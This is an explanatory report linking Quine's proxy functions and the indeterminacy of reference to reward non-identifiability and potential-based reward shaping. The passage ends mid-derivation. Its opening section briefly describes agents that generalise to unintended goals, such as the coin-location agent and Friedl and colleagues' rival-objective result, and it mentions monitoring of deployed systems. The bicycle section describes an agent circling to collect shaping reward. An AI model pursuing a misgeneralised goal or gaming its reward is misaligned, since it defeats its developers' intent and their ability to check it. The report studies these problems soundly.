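# Quine's proxy functions and reward transformations that preserve optimal policies

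## Background on rewards, reference and three ways a choice can be left open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, the reward. A reward function fixes the score for every step the agent might take. Engineers usually write the reward function and let training find the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and more data will not always narrow them down. If several explain a system's behaviour equally well, is there a fact about which one it pursues?

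Philosophers of language encountered a similar problem decades ago. W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam argued that one can systematically change what the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. Quine concluded that no fact settles which assignment is right. The literatures on reference and rewards have developed almost entirely separately, and nobody seems to have compared them at length, so most of the connections this report draws between them are its own inferences rather than published results.

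### Why the question matters for trained systems

People who infer a system's goals from its behaviour mostly want to know what it will do in untested situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, the goals "get the coin" and "get to that spot" would have produced the same behaviour, so nobody could have told them apart by watching the agent.

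Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two objectives make the same policies optimal under every condition that training covers. Suppose that a rival objective fits the training environment as well as the intended one, but elsewhere leads to results that are very poor by the developers' own standard. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method which may return any agent that performs optimally in training may then return one that follows the rival objective once conditions change. They do not prove that it will, and their result concerns methods that do not favour one capable agent over another, whereas real training methods do.

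Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured some of that leaning. They trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some on a single goal and some on two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings in all, and counted which object it reached first. Training had not fixed the answer for unfamiliar pairs, but one score per object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally affected the choice more than colour did, and preferences formed in the first stage of training persisted after the second. These are toy mazes, and "preference" here means only a frequency of choice, but the result is evidence against the idea that a system has no definite leanings wherever its training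 left the matter open.

Researchers now also try to infer the goals of language models. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes monitoring behaviour as a leading proposal for checking whether a deployed system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. In its tests, classifiers identified the motivations of language-model agents from their actions almost perfectly, but identified their belief systems only 34% of the time. The tests used a fixed list of 36 possible profiles, which an observer outside the tests would not have. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective that a language model learned in training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) produces a probability distribution over candidate reward functions instead of a single answer, and treats a wide distribution as a sign that many candidates fit. *Learning from Failures*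 (2025) tries to shrink the set of candidates by concentrating on the comparisons that a reward model gets wrong or is uncertain about. These methods share the working assumption that the system has an objective and that better evidence will identify it more precisely.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are there to be measured in this way. If a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system itself. Their argument relies partly on how loosely people describe goals. A reward function gives an exact number for every step, but the problem remains because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

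Beliefs raise a parallel difficulty. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single quantity inferred from a capable model's outputs, read as a degree of belief, helps an observer predict how the model will respond to new prompts. This makes it useful to talk about the model's beliefs, but it does not show that only one assignment of beliefs would help predict those responses. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments in one population. Two different internal models of the disease fit all the behaviour an observer could see in that population, yet they lead to opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

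### Decision processes and the two-room example

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out in these terms:

- A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is something it can do there.
- Transition probabilities give the chance, for each state s and action a, of landing in each possible next state s'.
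- The reward function gives a number R(s, a, s') to each such step.
- The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value.
- A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.
- The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows that policy.

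Single actions have values too. If the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards, it can expect

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s') + γV(s'),

where the average runs over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected discounted reward.

A world with two states, the rooms Left and Right, is small enough to calculate by hand. In either room the agent can stay where it is or move to the other room, and both actions always succeed. A step earns 1 if it ends in Right and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 0.5.

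The obvious plan is to move from Left and stay in Right, which earns 1 at every step. Starting in Right, V(Right) = 1 + 0.5 × V(Right), so V(Right) = 2. Starting in Left, the move earns 1 and puts the agent in Right, so V(Left) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. To check that nothing beats the plan, take each action once and then go back to the plan:

| Room | Action | Reward for the step | Discounted value of the next room | Total |
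|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | stay | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Left | move | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Right | stay | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Right | move | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |

The wrong action is worth 1 in both rooms and the right action is worth 2, so the plan is the only optimal policy.

An observer who knows how the rooms work sees the agent move to Right and stay there, and assumes that it acts optimally. A reward of 1 for ending in Right fits this behavior, and so does a reward of 10. A reward of 0 for every step also fits, because every action is then optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can exclude the all-zero function. Potential shaping gives less obvious candidates by assigning a number to each room and adding a difference between these numbers to each reward.

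A reward class is a set of reward functions that a given kind of evidence cannot distinguish. Skalse and colleagues note that the set will often contain more than one function, even with unlimited data. They also observe that this does no harm if every function in the set leads to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, someone who only wants an agent to end up in Right need not care whether the reward for getting there is 1 or 10.

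### Names, predicates and interpretations

A name, such as "Beth", stands for one object. A predicate, such as "is female" or "is older than", is true of some objects or pairs of objects, and the set of these is its extension. An interpretation has a domain, which is the collection of things under discussion. It assigns an object from the domain to each name and an extension to each predicate. Together, these assignments determine whether each sentence of the language is true or false.

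The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* uses a family of six as an example. "Kelly is female" is true because Kelly belongs to the extension of "is female", which consists of Beth, Shannon, Kelly and Paige. The same sentences can be about numbers if "Beth" stands for 2, "Matt" stands for 3, "is female" applies to even numbers, "is male" applies to primes, and "is older than" means "is greater than". "Beth is both female and male", which was false of the family, is then true because 2 is an even prime, and "Beth is older than Matt" changes from true to false.

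Anyone who knew which of the original sentences were true could use that knowledge to reject the number interpretation. Quine's proxy functions map objects one-to-one to objects and reinterpret names and predicates together. This leaves every truth value unchanged, so knowing which sentences are true is not enough to rule out these reinterpretations.

### Underdetermination, indeterminacy and redundancy

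Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bag may hold one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and the total doesn't settle which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce underdetermination, in which there is a fact of the matter but the evidence doesn't settle it. Looking in the bag would settle this case, but no observation could settle some others. For example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Newton believed it was at rest, so he thought there was a fact that no evidence could establish.

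Indeterminacy means that there is no fact to be settled. For example, there is no fact about Hamlet's blood type. The play never mentions it, and there is no Hamlet outside the play to test, so no investigation could discover it.

Quine held that no fact settles what a word refers to. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits as a translation, but so does "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found only the ordinary underdetermination of theories by data. Physical theories are underdetermined too, and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation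 has a further problem, because rival translations would still fit even if we had a complete theory of nature that included every physical fact and all of people's dispositions to speak. Since he also believed that the physical facts determine all the facts there are, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Someone who rejects that belief can reply that facts about meaning are only hidden, or are not physical.

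A choice between two descriptions is redundant when both express the same fact in different notation. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and it would be silly to ask which is the real freezing point. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) notes that Davidson sometimes compared the indeterminacy of meaning to a choice between such scales. If the comparison is good, we can accept that different reference schemes work equally well without concluding that anything is missing.

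Researchers who study rewards already draw part of this distinction under other names. Amin and Singh say that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states differ from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 only in their units, as dollars differ from cents, because both lists produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment. They call this representational unidentifiability, and it matches redundancy. Their experimental unidentifiability is closer to underdetermination, since two reward functions both fit the behaviour seen so far but a new environment could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, agree that rescaling is "unproblematic". They add an ambiguity that further environments may not remove. It arises when the observer does not know the agent's planner, which is the procedure, rational or not, that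 the agent uses to turn a reward function into behaviour. Both papers assume that the agent has a true reward function, so indeterminacy in Quine's sense does not arise in them.

There are three views of how rewards and reference relate. The first is that a reward class is an exact form of semantic indeterminacy, so there is no fact about which of its reward functions the agent pursues. The second is that equivalent reward functions express the same incentives in different notation, so nothing is left open. The third is that the two cases differ in structure, because a proxy function reinterprets names and predicates together, while a change of reward leaves the rest of the decision process as it was.

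## How reinterpretation can change reference and keep every truth value

If "London" came to stand for Mount Everest and nothing else changed, the truth of "London is foggy" would depend on the weather in the Himalayas, and many true sentences about London would become false. Quine's proxy functions avoid this by reinterpreting the predicates along with the names, so the changes cancel out within each sentence.

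### Quine's construction

Quine first used proxy functions to ask when objects of one kind can replace objects of another. In "Ontological Reduction and the World of Numbers" (1964), he considered replacing physical objects with numbers. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any true theory has an interpretation on which it is only about the natural numbers. Quine did not count this as replacement, because the proof gives no rule for finding the number that corresponds to a given object. Kemp (2017), in *Is Everything a Set?*, traces the idea through "Ontological Relativity" (1968) to "Things and Their Place in Theories" (1981), where Quine concludes that reference is inscrutable.

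Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes the general version from Quine's late book *Pursuit of Truth*. With names added, it goes as follows:

1. Take a function f that gives each object x a proxy, f(x). No two objects may share a proxy, and the function must be explicit, so that anyone who can specify x can also specify f(x).
2. Let each name stand for the proxy of the object it used to stand for.
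3. Let each predicate be true of the proxies of the objects it used to be true of. Treat relations such as "is older than" in the same way, pair by pair.

The wording of every sentence stays the same. Kemp's examples of proxies include the set whose only member is x, the integer after x and, for physical objects, the whole universe except x. With the last of these, "Spot is spotted" means that the universe minus Spot is the universe minus a spotted thing, which is true just when Spot is spotted. Kemp points out that such a shift need not add or remove any objects. If a theory's objects already include both Spot and the rest of the universe, they stay the same, and only the pairing of words with objects changes.

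Reynolds uses a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Kirk. The proxy of London is Everest, the proxy of Everest is the Moon, and the proxy of the Moon is London. Everything else is its own proxy. Suppose the domain contains only these three objects, and only London is foggy. We can use "is older than" as an example of a relation, since the Moon is older than Everest and Everest is older than London.

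| Expression | Original interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | true of London | true of Everest |
| "is older than" | Moon–Everest, Moon–London, Everest–London | London–Moon, London–Everest, Moon–Everest |

"London is foggy" is still true, because "London" now stands for Everest and "is foggy" is now true of Everest. "Everest is older than London" is also still true, because it now concerns the Moon and Everest, in that order, and that pair is in the new extension of "is older than". "London is older than the Moon" was false and stays false, because it now concerns Everest and London, in that order, and that pair is not in the new extension. "Is older than" no longer means what it did, since it now applies to London and the Moon, in that order.

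Three objects can be rearranged in six ways (counting the one that leaves them all in place), and each gives a scheme with the same truth values. Ten objects can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways.

### Why the method always works

The proof starts with the simplest sentences and proceeds to more complex ones. Let D be the original domain and D* the set of proxies, where each member of D* is the proxy of exactly one member of D. In the London case, D* is the same set as D.

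In the original interpretation, a name stands for the object a, and the simple sentence "a is P" is true if a belongs to the extension of P. After reinterpretation, the name stands for f(a), which belongs to the new extension exactly when a belonged to the old one, so the sentence keeps its truth value. The same reasoning covers pairs of objects. It would fail if two objects shared a proxy, because f(a) could then belong to the new extension when only the other object had belonged to the old one. "London is identical to Everest" would also become true if London and Everest had the same proxy.

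The truth value of "not A" depends only on the truth value of A, and the truth value of "A and B" depends only on the truth values of A and B. So a reinterpretation that preserves the truth values of the parts also preserves the truth value of the compound sentence.

The generalisation "something is foggy" contains no name, so we need to consider the formula "x is foggy", which is true or false only once x stands for some object. We therefore prove a slightly more general claim, that a formula is true of certain objects under the old interpretation if and only if it is true of their proxies under the new one. Suppose this holds for a formula A(x). If some d in D makes A(x) true under the old interpretation, then f(d) makes it true under the new one. Conversely, if some e in D* makes A(x) true under the new interpretation, then e is the proxy of some d in D, and that d makes A(x) true under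 the old one. "Something is A" therefore keeps its truth value. So does "everything is A", because it is equivalent to "it is not the case that something is not A".

Every sentence of the language results from a finite number of these steps, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

This covers languages with names, predicates, identity, "not", "and", "something" and "everything". English also has words like "necessarily", whose effect depends on more than the extensions of the words around them. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, warns that such devices may need extra adjustments, and mentions his own very general version of the result for languages that contain them. Philosophers disagree about what the result implies about reference, but not about the mathematics. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the corresponding step in Putnam's argument "pretty trivial".

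### Davidson's version

Davidson came to the same result by asking how people with finite minds can understand infinitely many sentences. His answer, as Williams presents it, was that a short list of axioms would be enough to work out the conditions under which each sentence is true. For a tiny language with one name and one predicate, the axioms might be these:

- "Asa" refers to Asa.
- A name followed by "runs" is a true sentence if and only if the referent of the name runs.

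It follows that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. With ten names and ten predicates, 20 axioms of this sort, one for each word, replace 100 axioms for whole sentences. Williams adds that axioms about whole sentences are not enough, even in principle, once a language contains sentences like "something runs". For Davidson, the only role of reference is to help state when sentences are true.

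To choose the axioms, Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of the language and watches which sentences speakers hold true, and when. Suppose that they hold "Asa runs" true just when Asa runs. An interpreter who decides that "Asa" refers to Beth, and leaves "runs" alone, will wrongly conclude that the sentence is true when Beth runs. But the interpreter can change both axioms:

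- "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend.
- A name followed by "runs" is a true sentence if and only if the referent of the name is the best friend of someone who runs.

If Beth is Asa's best friend, "Asa runs" is now true if and only if Beth is the best friend of someone who runs. Beth meets this condition whenever Asa runs. The converse requires that Beth be nobody else's best friend. If she were also Carl's, the sentence would be true whenever Carl ran, even if Asa didn't. Mapping people to their best friends is therefore a good illustration, but it is not always a proxy function. Williams's general recipe avoids this problem by using a one-to-one mapping.

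The recipe can also make a name refer to anything. To make "Aristotle" refer to a small furry creature near Alpha Centauri, we make Aristotle and the creature each other's proxies, keep every other object as its own proxy, and reinterpret the predicates to match. Williams remarks that even "that", said while pointing at a ball in one's hand, could refer to the *Titanic*. Davidson accepted the consequence that no fact settles whether "Asa" refers to any particular thing.

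### Putnam's cats and cherries

Matching the actual truth values may seem too easy, because we also expect an interpretation to get truth values right in situations that have not arisen. If the new scheme listed Everest as the only thing "is foggy" applies to, "London is foggy" would remain true even if London's weather cleared. Defining the predicate as "is the proxy of something foggy" fixes this, as long as all the proxies exist.

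Putnam made the guarantee explicit in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He took the sentence "A cat is on a mat", left "is on" alone, and let the extensions of "cat" and "mat" vary with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| Some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
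| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

In the last row the sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark. Under the ordinary interpretation the sentence is also true in the first two rows and false in the last, so the two interpretations agree in every possible situation. In the actual world some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, so "cat" refers to cherries on Putnam's scheme.

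This handles only one sentence, and other sentences about cats would need further changes. An appendix to the book extends the result to a whole language. Reynolds shows how to do the same for London by using the London–Everest–Moon function in any world where all three exist and letting everything be its own proxy in any other world.

### Words and whole sentences

Quine held both the inscrutability of reference and the indeterminacy of translation, but they are different theses. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he describes inscrutability of reference as a case where different interpretations of the words offset one another, so the translation of the whole sentence stays the same. Indeterminacy of translation would go further, because rival translations of a whole sentence would not be equivalent.

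Proxy functions do not support this stronger claim, because they leave the truth values of whole sentences unchanged. Someone can accept the permutation theorem and still believe that every foreign sentence has a single correct translation. Quine's rabbit example illustrates the indeterminacy of reference, because the rival readings of "gavagai" disagree about what the word refers to but not about when the sentence is true.

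### Whether the evidence really is the same

The permutation argument depends on the premise that a theory of meaning has to fit only data about whole sentences. *The Price of Inscrutability* calls this premise "sentential constraints". Quine had a reason to accept it, since according to Kemp he thought that any difference in meaning must show up in behaviour, specifically in assent to sentences and dissent from them. Someone who accepts the premise can still ask whether a proxy scheme fits the data as well as the ordinary scheme does.

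Reynolds argues that it does not. On the London scheme, an interpreter translates "London is foggy" as something like "the proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy". Now suppose a speaker gets convincing but misleading evidence that Everest does not exist. When she sees the fog, she will still assent to "London is foggy" but not to the sentence about proxies, because she will think London has no proxy. So the two sentences have different links to experience, which is the kind of evidence Quine allowed.

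Reynolds thinks Putnam's guarantee of agreement in all possible worlds does not help, because a speaker who stopped believing in Everest would also stop believing the guarantee. Numbers might work better as proxies, since nobody expects to find evidence that the number 1 does not exist. But Quine held that experience could in principle lead us to revise mathematics. Using numbers would also support only the weaker conclusion that "London" refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly make us doubt. A conditional rule is more promising, under which London's proxy is Everest if Everest exists and London otherwise.

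Even if some such rule deals with experience, Reynolds finds a mismatch in what people infer. From "London is foggy" we infer that something is foggy and that something is London. From the sentence about proxies we also infer that London has a proxy. Reynolds credits Alexander George with the reply that we could draw this extra inference even if everything were its own proxy. No word would then have changed its reference, George argues, so the mismatch cannot be evidence about reference. Reynolds grants that the mismatch does not discredit the new scheme, but answers that Quine's argument needed the two translations to be equally good, and that they are not.

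This is a fair criticism of Quine's claim that the links to experience and inference stay unchanged. But it doesn't affect the theorem, and it depends mostly on how the interpreter words the new scheme. Kemp reads Quine as holding that two reference schemes are interchangeable whenever they give every sentence the same truth conditions. By that standard, the speaker's mistaken beliefs about Everest are irrelevant.

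Williams considers a stricter standard for interpreters, which requires the axioms to yield "'Asa runs' is true if and only if Asa runs" by following the grammar of the sentence, with no extra steps to swap one condition for an equivalent one. The ordinary axioms meet this standard, but the twisted ones fail because they directly yield a statement about best friends. However, the interpreter must first decide which statement the axioms should yield. Speakers hold "Asa runs" true when Asa runs, and also when Asa's best friend is the best friend of someone who runs. The evidence contains both regularities, so the interpreter still has to choose between the schemes, only at an earlier stage.

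An interpreter could try to choose between the regularities by asking which is a genuine law. If Asa existed and Beth did not, Asa could still run, but the condition about best friends would fail. This test rules out Beth as a proxy for Asa, but Williams notes that it does not rule out the set whose only member is Asa, since that set exists whenever Asa does.

A more natural suggestion is to prefer the simpler scheme, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. The twisted axioms are longer, but only in our vocabulary. Williams introduces a name, "Fasa", for Asa's proxy, and a predicate, "fruns", for being the proxy of something that runs. The twisted axioms then become "'Asa' refers to Fasa" and "a name followed by 'runs' is true if and only if the referent of the name fruns", which are as short as the originals. The ordinary scheme is therefore simpler only if some vocabularies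 are better than others for measuring simplicity.

### Whether it follows that words are ambiguous

Some critics accept that many schemes fit the evidence, but deny that they are therefore all correct. The logician Gottlob Frege would have said that "the book written by Kant" refers to nothing, since Kant wrote several books. Suppose that only speakers' behaviour gives "Fido" a reference, and that this behaviour fits a dog, the region of space and time that the dog occupies, and countless other proxies equally well. By Frege's standard, "Fido" would then refer to nothing, so "Fido is a dog" would not be true, and neither would almost anything else we say. They can take this as a reason to reject Quine's assumption that only behaviour determines reference.

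Quine could answer that "Fido" has a referent relative to a translation into some other language. But the words of that language have proxies too, so the same problem arises there. A better answer uses an approach that Williams describes, on which a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable scheme. Every sentence has the same truth value on all proxy schemes, so "Fido is a dog" is true on all of them, and the disaster that the critic predicts does not happen.

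The thesis is still hard to state without contradiction. One scheme has "Asa" refer to Asa and another has it refer to Beth, and we cannot consistently accept both. Davidson's solution was that each scheme is right for a different language, and that "English" names a cluster of languages that sound the same. Williams asks what could make a word in one of these languages refer to Asa instead of Beth, given that speakers behave the same way in all of them. He suggests that Davidson should have said only that either scheme is acceptable for interpreting people, without claiming that either is true. Two contradictory schemes can both be acceptable in this sense, just as two contradictory stories can be equally good at getting a child to sleep.

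### Causal constraints and "just more theory"

Many philosophers would say that the argument leaves out the obvious causal connection between the word "London" and the city. People founded London, lived there and passed its name on, and our use of the word goes back to them. Nothing similar connects the word with Everest. If reference requires such a connection, the London scheme is wrong even though it gets every truth value right.

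Putnam's model-theoretic argument is related to Quine's use of proxy functions but is more ambitious. A proxy function preserves the truth values given by an existing interpretation, whereas Putnam starts with a consistent theory that is as good as we could ever make it and looks for an interpretation that makes it true. Since the theory is consistent, some abstract structure satisfies it. If that structure has as many elements as the world has pieces, we can pair them off one-to-one and use the pairing to interpret the theory's words. The theory is then true of the world, and Putnam asked what it could mean to say that such a theory might still be false. Lewis observes that the same reasoning applies to almost any consistent theory, however bad, if the world has enough things in it.

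When critics proposed a causal constraint, Putnam replied that their proposal was just more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "Our uses of 'London' trace back to London". On the London scheme, "London" stands for Everest, and "trace back to" has a new extension that pairs our uses of the word with Everest. The added sentence stays true, so it doesn't rule out the scheme. A further sentence about what "trace back to" means could be reinterpreted in the same way.

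Lewis thinks this is a misunderstanding of what a constraint is. The causal theorist requires that a word actually be causally connected to its referent, not that the sentence about causes come out true on the interpretation. No such connection holds between "London" and Everest.

Putnam could ask what fixes the reference of "causal connection", and then ask the same about every word in the answer. Lewis concedes that the causal theorist can never win a debate under these rules. But the causal theorist may still be right, because the words in the answer may refer in just the way it describes. Lewis thinks a better motive for Putnam's reply is the idea that words refer as they do because we decide that they will. If that were so, any constraint on reference would be one more thing we say, but Lewis concludes that reference is not simply up to us.

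His distinction seems right, and it is enough to show that the permutation theorem does not by itself establish inscrutability. The theorem covers schemes that preserve truth values, and a correct scheme may have to do more. But the distinction does not settle which constraint is the real one. Davidson doubted that anyone could reduce reference to causation, and Williams has some sympathy with him because a causal account is hard to give even for the names of ordinary objects, and a complete one would also have to cover numbers, unobservable things and words like "every". Lewis himself thought that causal theories often work but sometimes fail.

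### Naturalness

Lewis preferred a constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, on the things that words refer to. Most collections of objects have nothing in common except that someone could list them together. Lewis's example of a miscellaneous object consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other classes reflect real similarities. Lewis held that these more natural things and classes are more eligible to be what our words refer to.

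Eligibility comes in degrees. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Cats need a long definition, but a random assortment of objects would need a far longer one. The correct interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what we believe. Lewis uses this balance to explain why people had words for cats and sticks long before they had any for the properties of quarks.

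The London scheme does badly by this standard because the predicate "is foggy" now applies to a mountain on account of the weather in a city thousands of miles away. Any definition of the new extension has to include the proxy function as well as fog. The names are not the problem, since Everest is about as respectable an object as London. The constraint also supplies the preferred vocabulary that the appeal to simplicity lacked, because we now have to spell out both "runs" and Williams's "fruns" in the language of physics, where "fruns" is no shorter than "runs".

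Proxy functions with a tidier rule are harder to exclude. Lewis says that rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, and he accepts a moderate amount of indeterminacy. His constraint would rule out cherries as the referents of "cat" but might leave open whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their temporal stages.

Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations. Drobňák replies that comparisons of naturalness work properly if we define all the candidates in terms of the same fundamental properties and relations.

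*Lewis on magnetism* raises a different doubt by arguing that Lewis was attacking Putnam's claim that our total theory cannot be false, not trying to settle the reference of individual words. Proxy functions preserve the truth value of every sentence, so naturalness can only break the tie between two proxy schemes. *Lewis on magnetism* sees no reason for naturalness to play that role, since linguists could just as well choose whichever meanings are easiest to work with. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what "London" refers to will have an answer, but Quine and Davidson denied that there is such a fact.

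### Whether the argument applies to one's own language

All these replies try to explain what makes words refer to things. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) holds that this question does not arise for our own language. He imagines anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. They may well find many interpretations that make the recorded sentences true, and nobody should be surprised if they cannot choose between them. The result is alarming only if we are in the same position with the words we are now using.

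Van Fraassen uses a dilemma to argue that rival interpretations are not a problem. If we cannot describe the things in the world, we cannot pick out any function from words to things, so we have no rival interpretation to worry about. If we can describe them, we can also say which interpretations are wrong. For example, an interpretation of our language is wrong if it assigns anything other than cats to "cat".

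Only the second half of the dilemma bears on Quine, because he required proxy functions to be explicit. We can describe the London function, so van Fraassen would say we can see that it gives "London" the wrong referent. He makes a similar point about theories. Suppose a theory implies that infinitely many things are water, when there are only finitely many water molecules. The theory may be true on some interpretations, but "water" doesn't refer to water on any of them. A theory that is true only on such interpretations is false in our own language.

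Van Fraassen calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It is not a necessary truth, since English could have developed so that "cat" denoted rats, but nobody who uses the word can coherently deny it. To worry that "cat" might not denote cats is to worry that there are cats that "cat" does not denote, and van Fraassen thinks that an English speaker who says there are such cats makes no sense. *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* similarly concludes that, because our language contains its own semantics, we cannot conceive of the permutation argument as applying directly to that language.

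Quine could agree with much of this. According to Kemp, Quine regarded "'London' refers to London" as a triviality that we accept when we take our own language for granted, and added that nothing in our behaviour would change if we reinterpreted "refers" along with everything else. The disagreement is over whether the triviality leaves any further question open, and van Fraassen has not clearly settled it. *Van Fraassen's Dissolution of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* (1999) argues that his reply is unsuccessful as it stands but contains the outline of one that might succeed.

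The reply does not help with someone else's words, even if it works for one's own. Van Fraassen's example is Piet, a Dutch speaker who is learning English and asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for cats. The answer is not trivial for Piet, who has to look at how English speakers behave to find it. An observer trying to recover an agent's reward function is in a similar position, with a record of what the agent does but no shared language in which the answer would be trivial.

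## Which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies unchanged

The permutation theorem shows that proxy functions preserve every truth value, but it does not list all the interpretations that do. The theorems about rewards describe every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment (the states, actions and transition probabilities, without the reward). They also describe what an engineer can safely add to a reward without knowing the environment.

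A change to the reward function preserves the optimal policies if it keeps the set of optimal policies exactly the same. Replacing every reward with 0 does not qualify, because it makes every policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also count a policy as optimal only if it takes a best action in every state, including states it would never reach.

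### Positive scaling

If we multiply every reward by 10, every sum of discounted rewards becomes 10 times as large, and so does each action's value. The best action in each state is therefore still the best. In the two rooms, the right action's value rises from 2 to 20, and the wrong action's from 1 to 10.

The multiplier has to be positive. Multiplying by 0 makes all actions equally good, and multiplying by −1 makes the worst policies optimal. Multiplying by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities and discount.

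### How a bonus can change the task

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal gets no guidance along the way, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who proposed in 1938 to build up complex behaviour in animals from simple steps.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. They report that it drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, the agent earned reward while heading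 towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, the final step to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 97, and each detour of one step back and one step forward lowers the total by 2. If we add a bonus of 3 for each step forward between positions, the direct ride earns 106, but each detour now raises the total by 1, because the step forward gives 2 and the step back still gives −1. The agent can therefore always earn more by making another detour before reaching the goal.

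We can fix this by taking the 3 back whenever the bicycle moves away from the goal, so that a detour again lowers the total reward by 2. We can also describe the corrected bonus by giving the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. The bonus for a step is then the number for the new position minus the number for the old one. Every ride from the first position to the goal now earns 9 more than it originally did, however many detours it includes, so the rides keep their original ranking.

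### Why potential shaping is safe

Potential shaping is the general form of this correction. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward as follows:

new R(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. Such a bonus equals the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, where the potential is a function that assigns a number to each state. They also traced some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack this form. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

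To see why it works, suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

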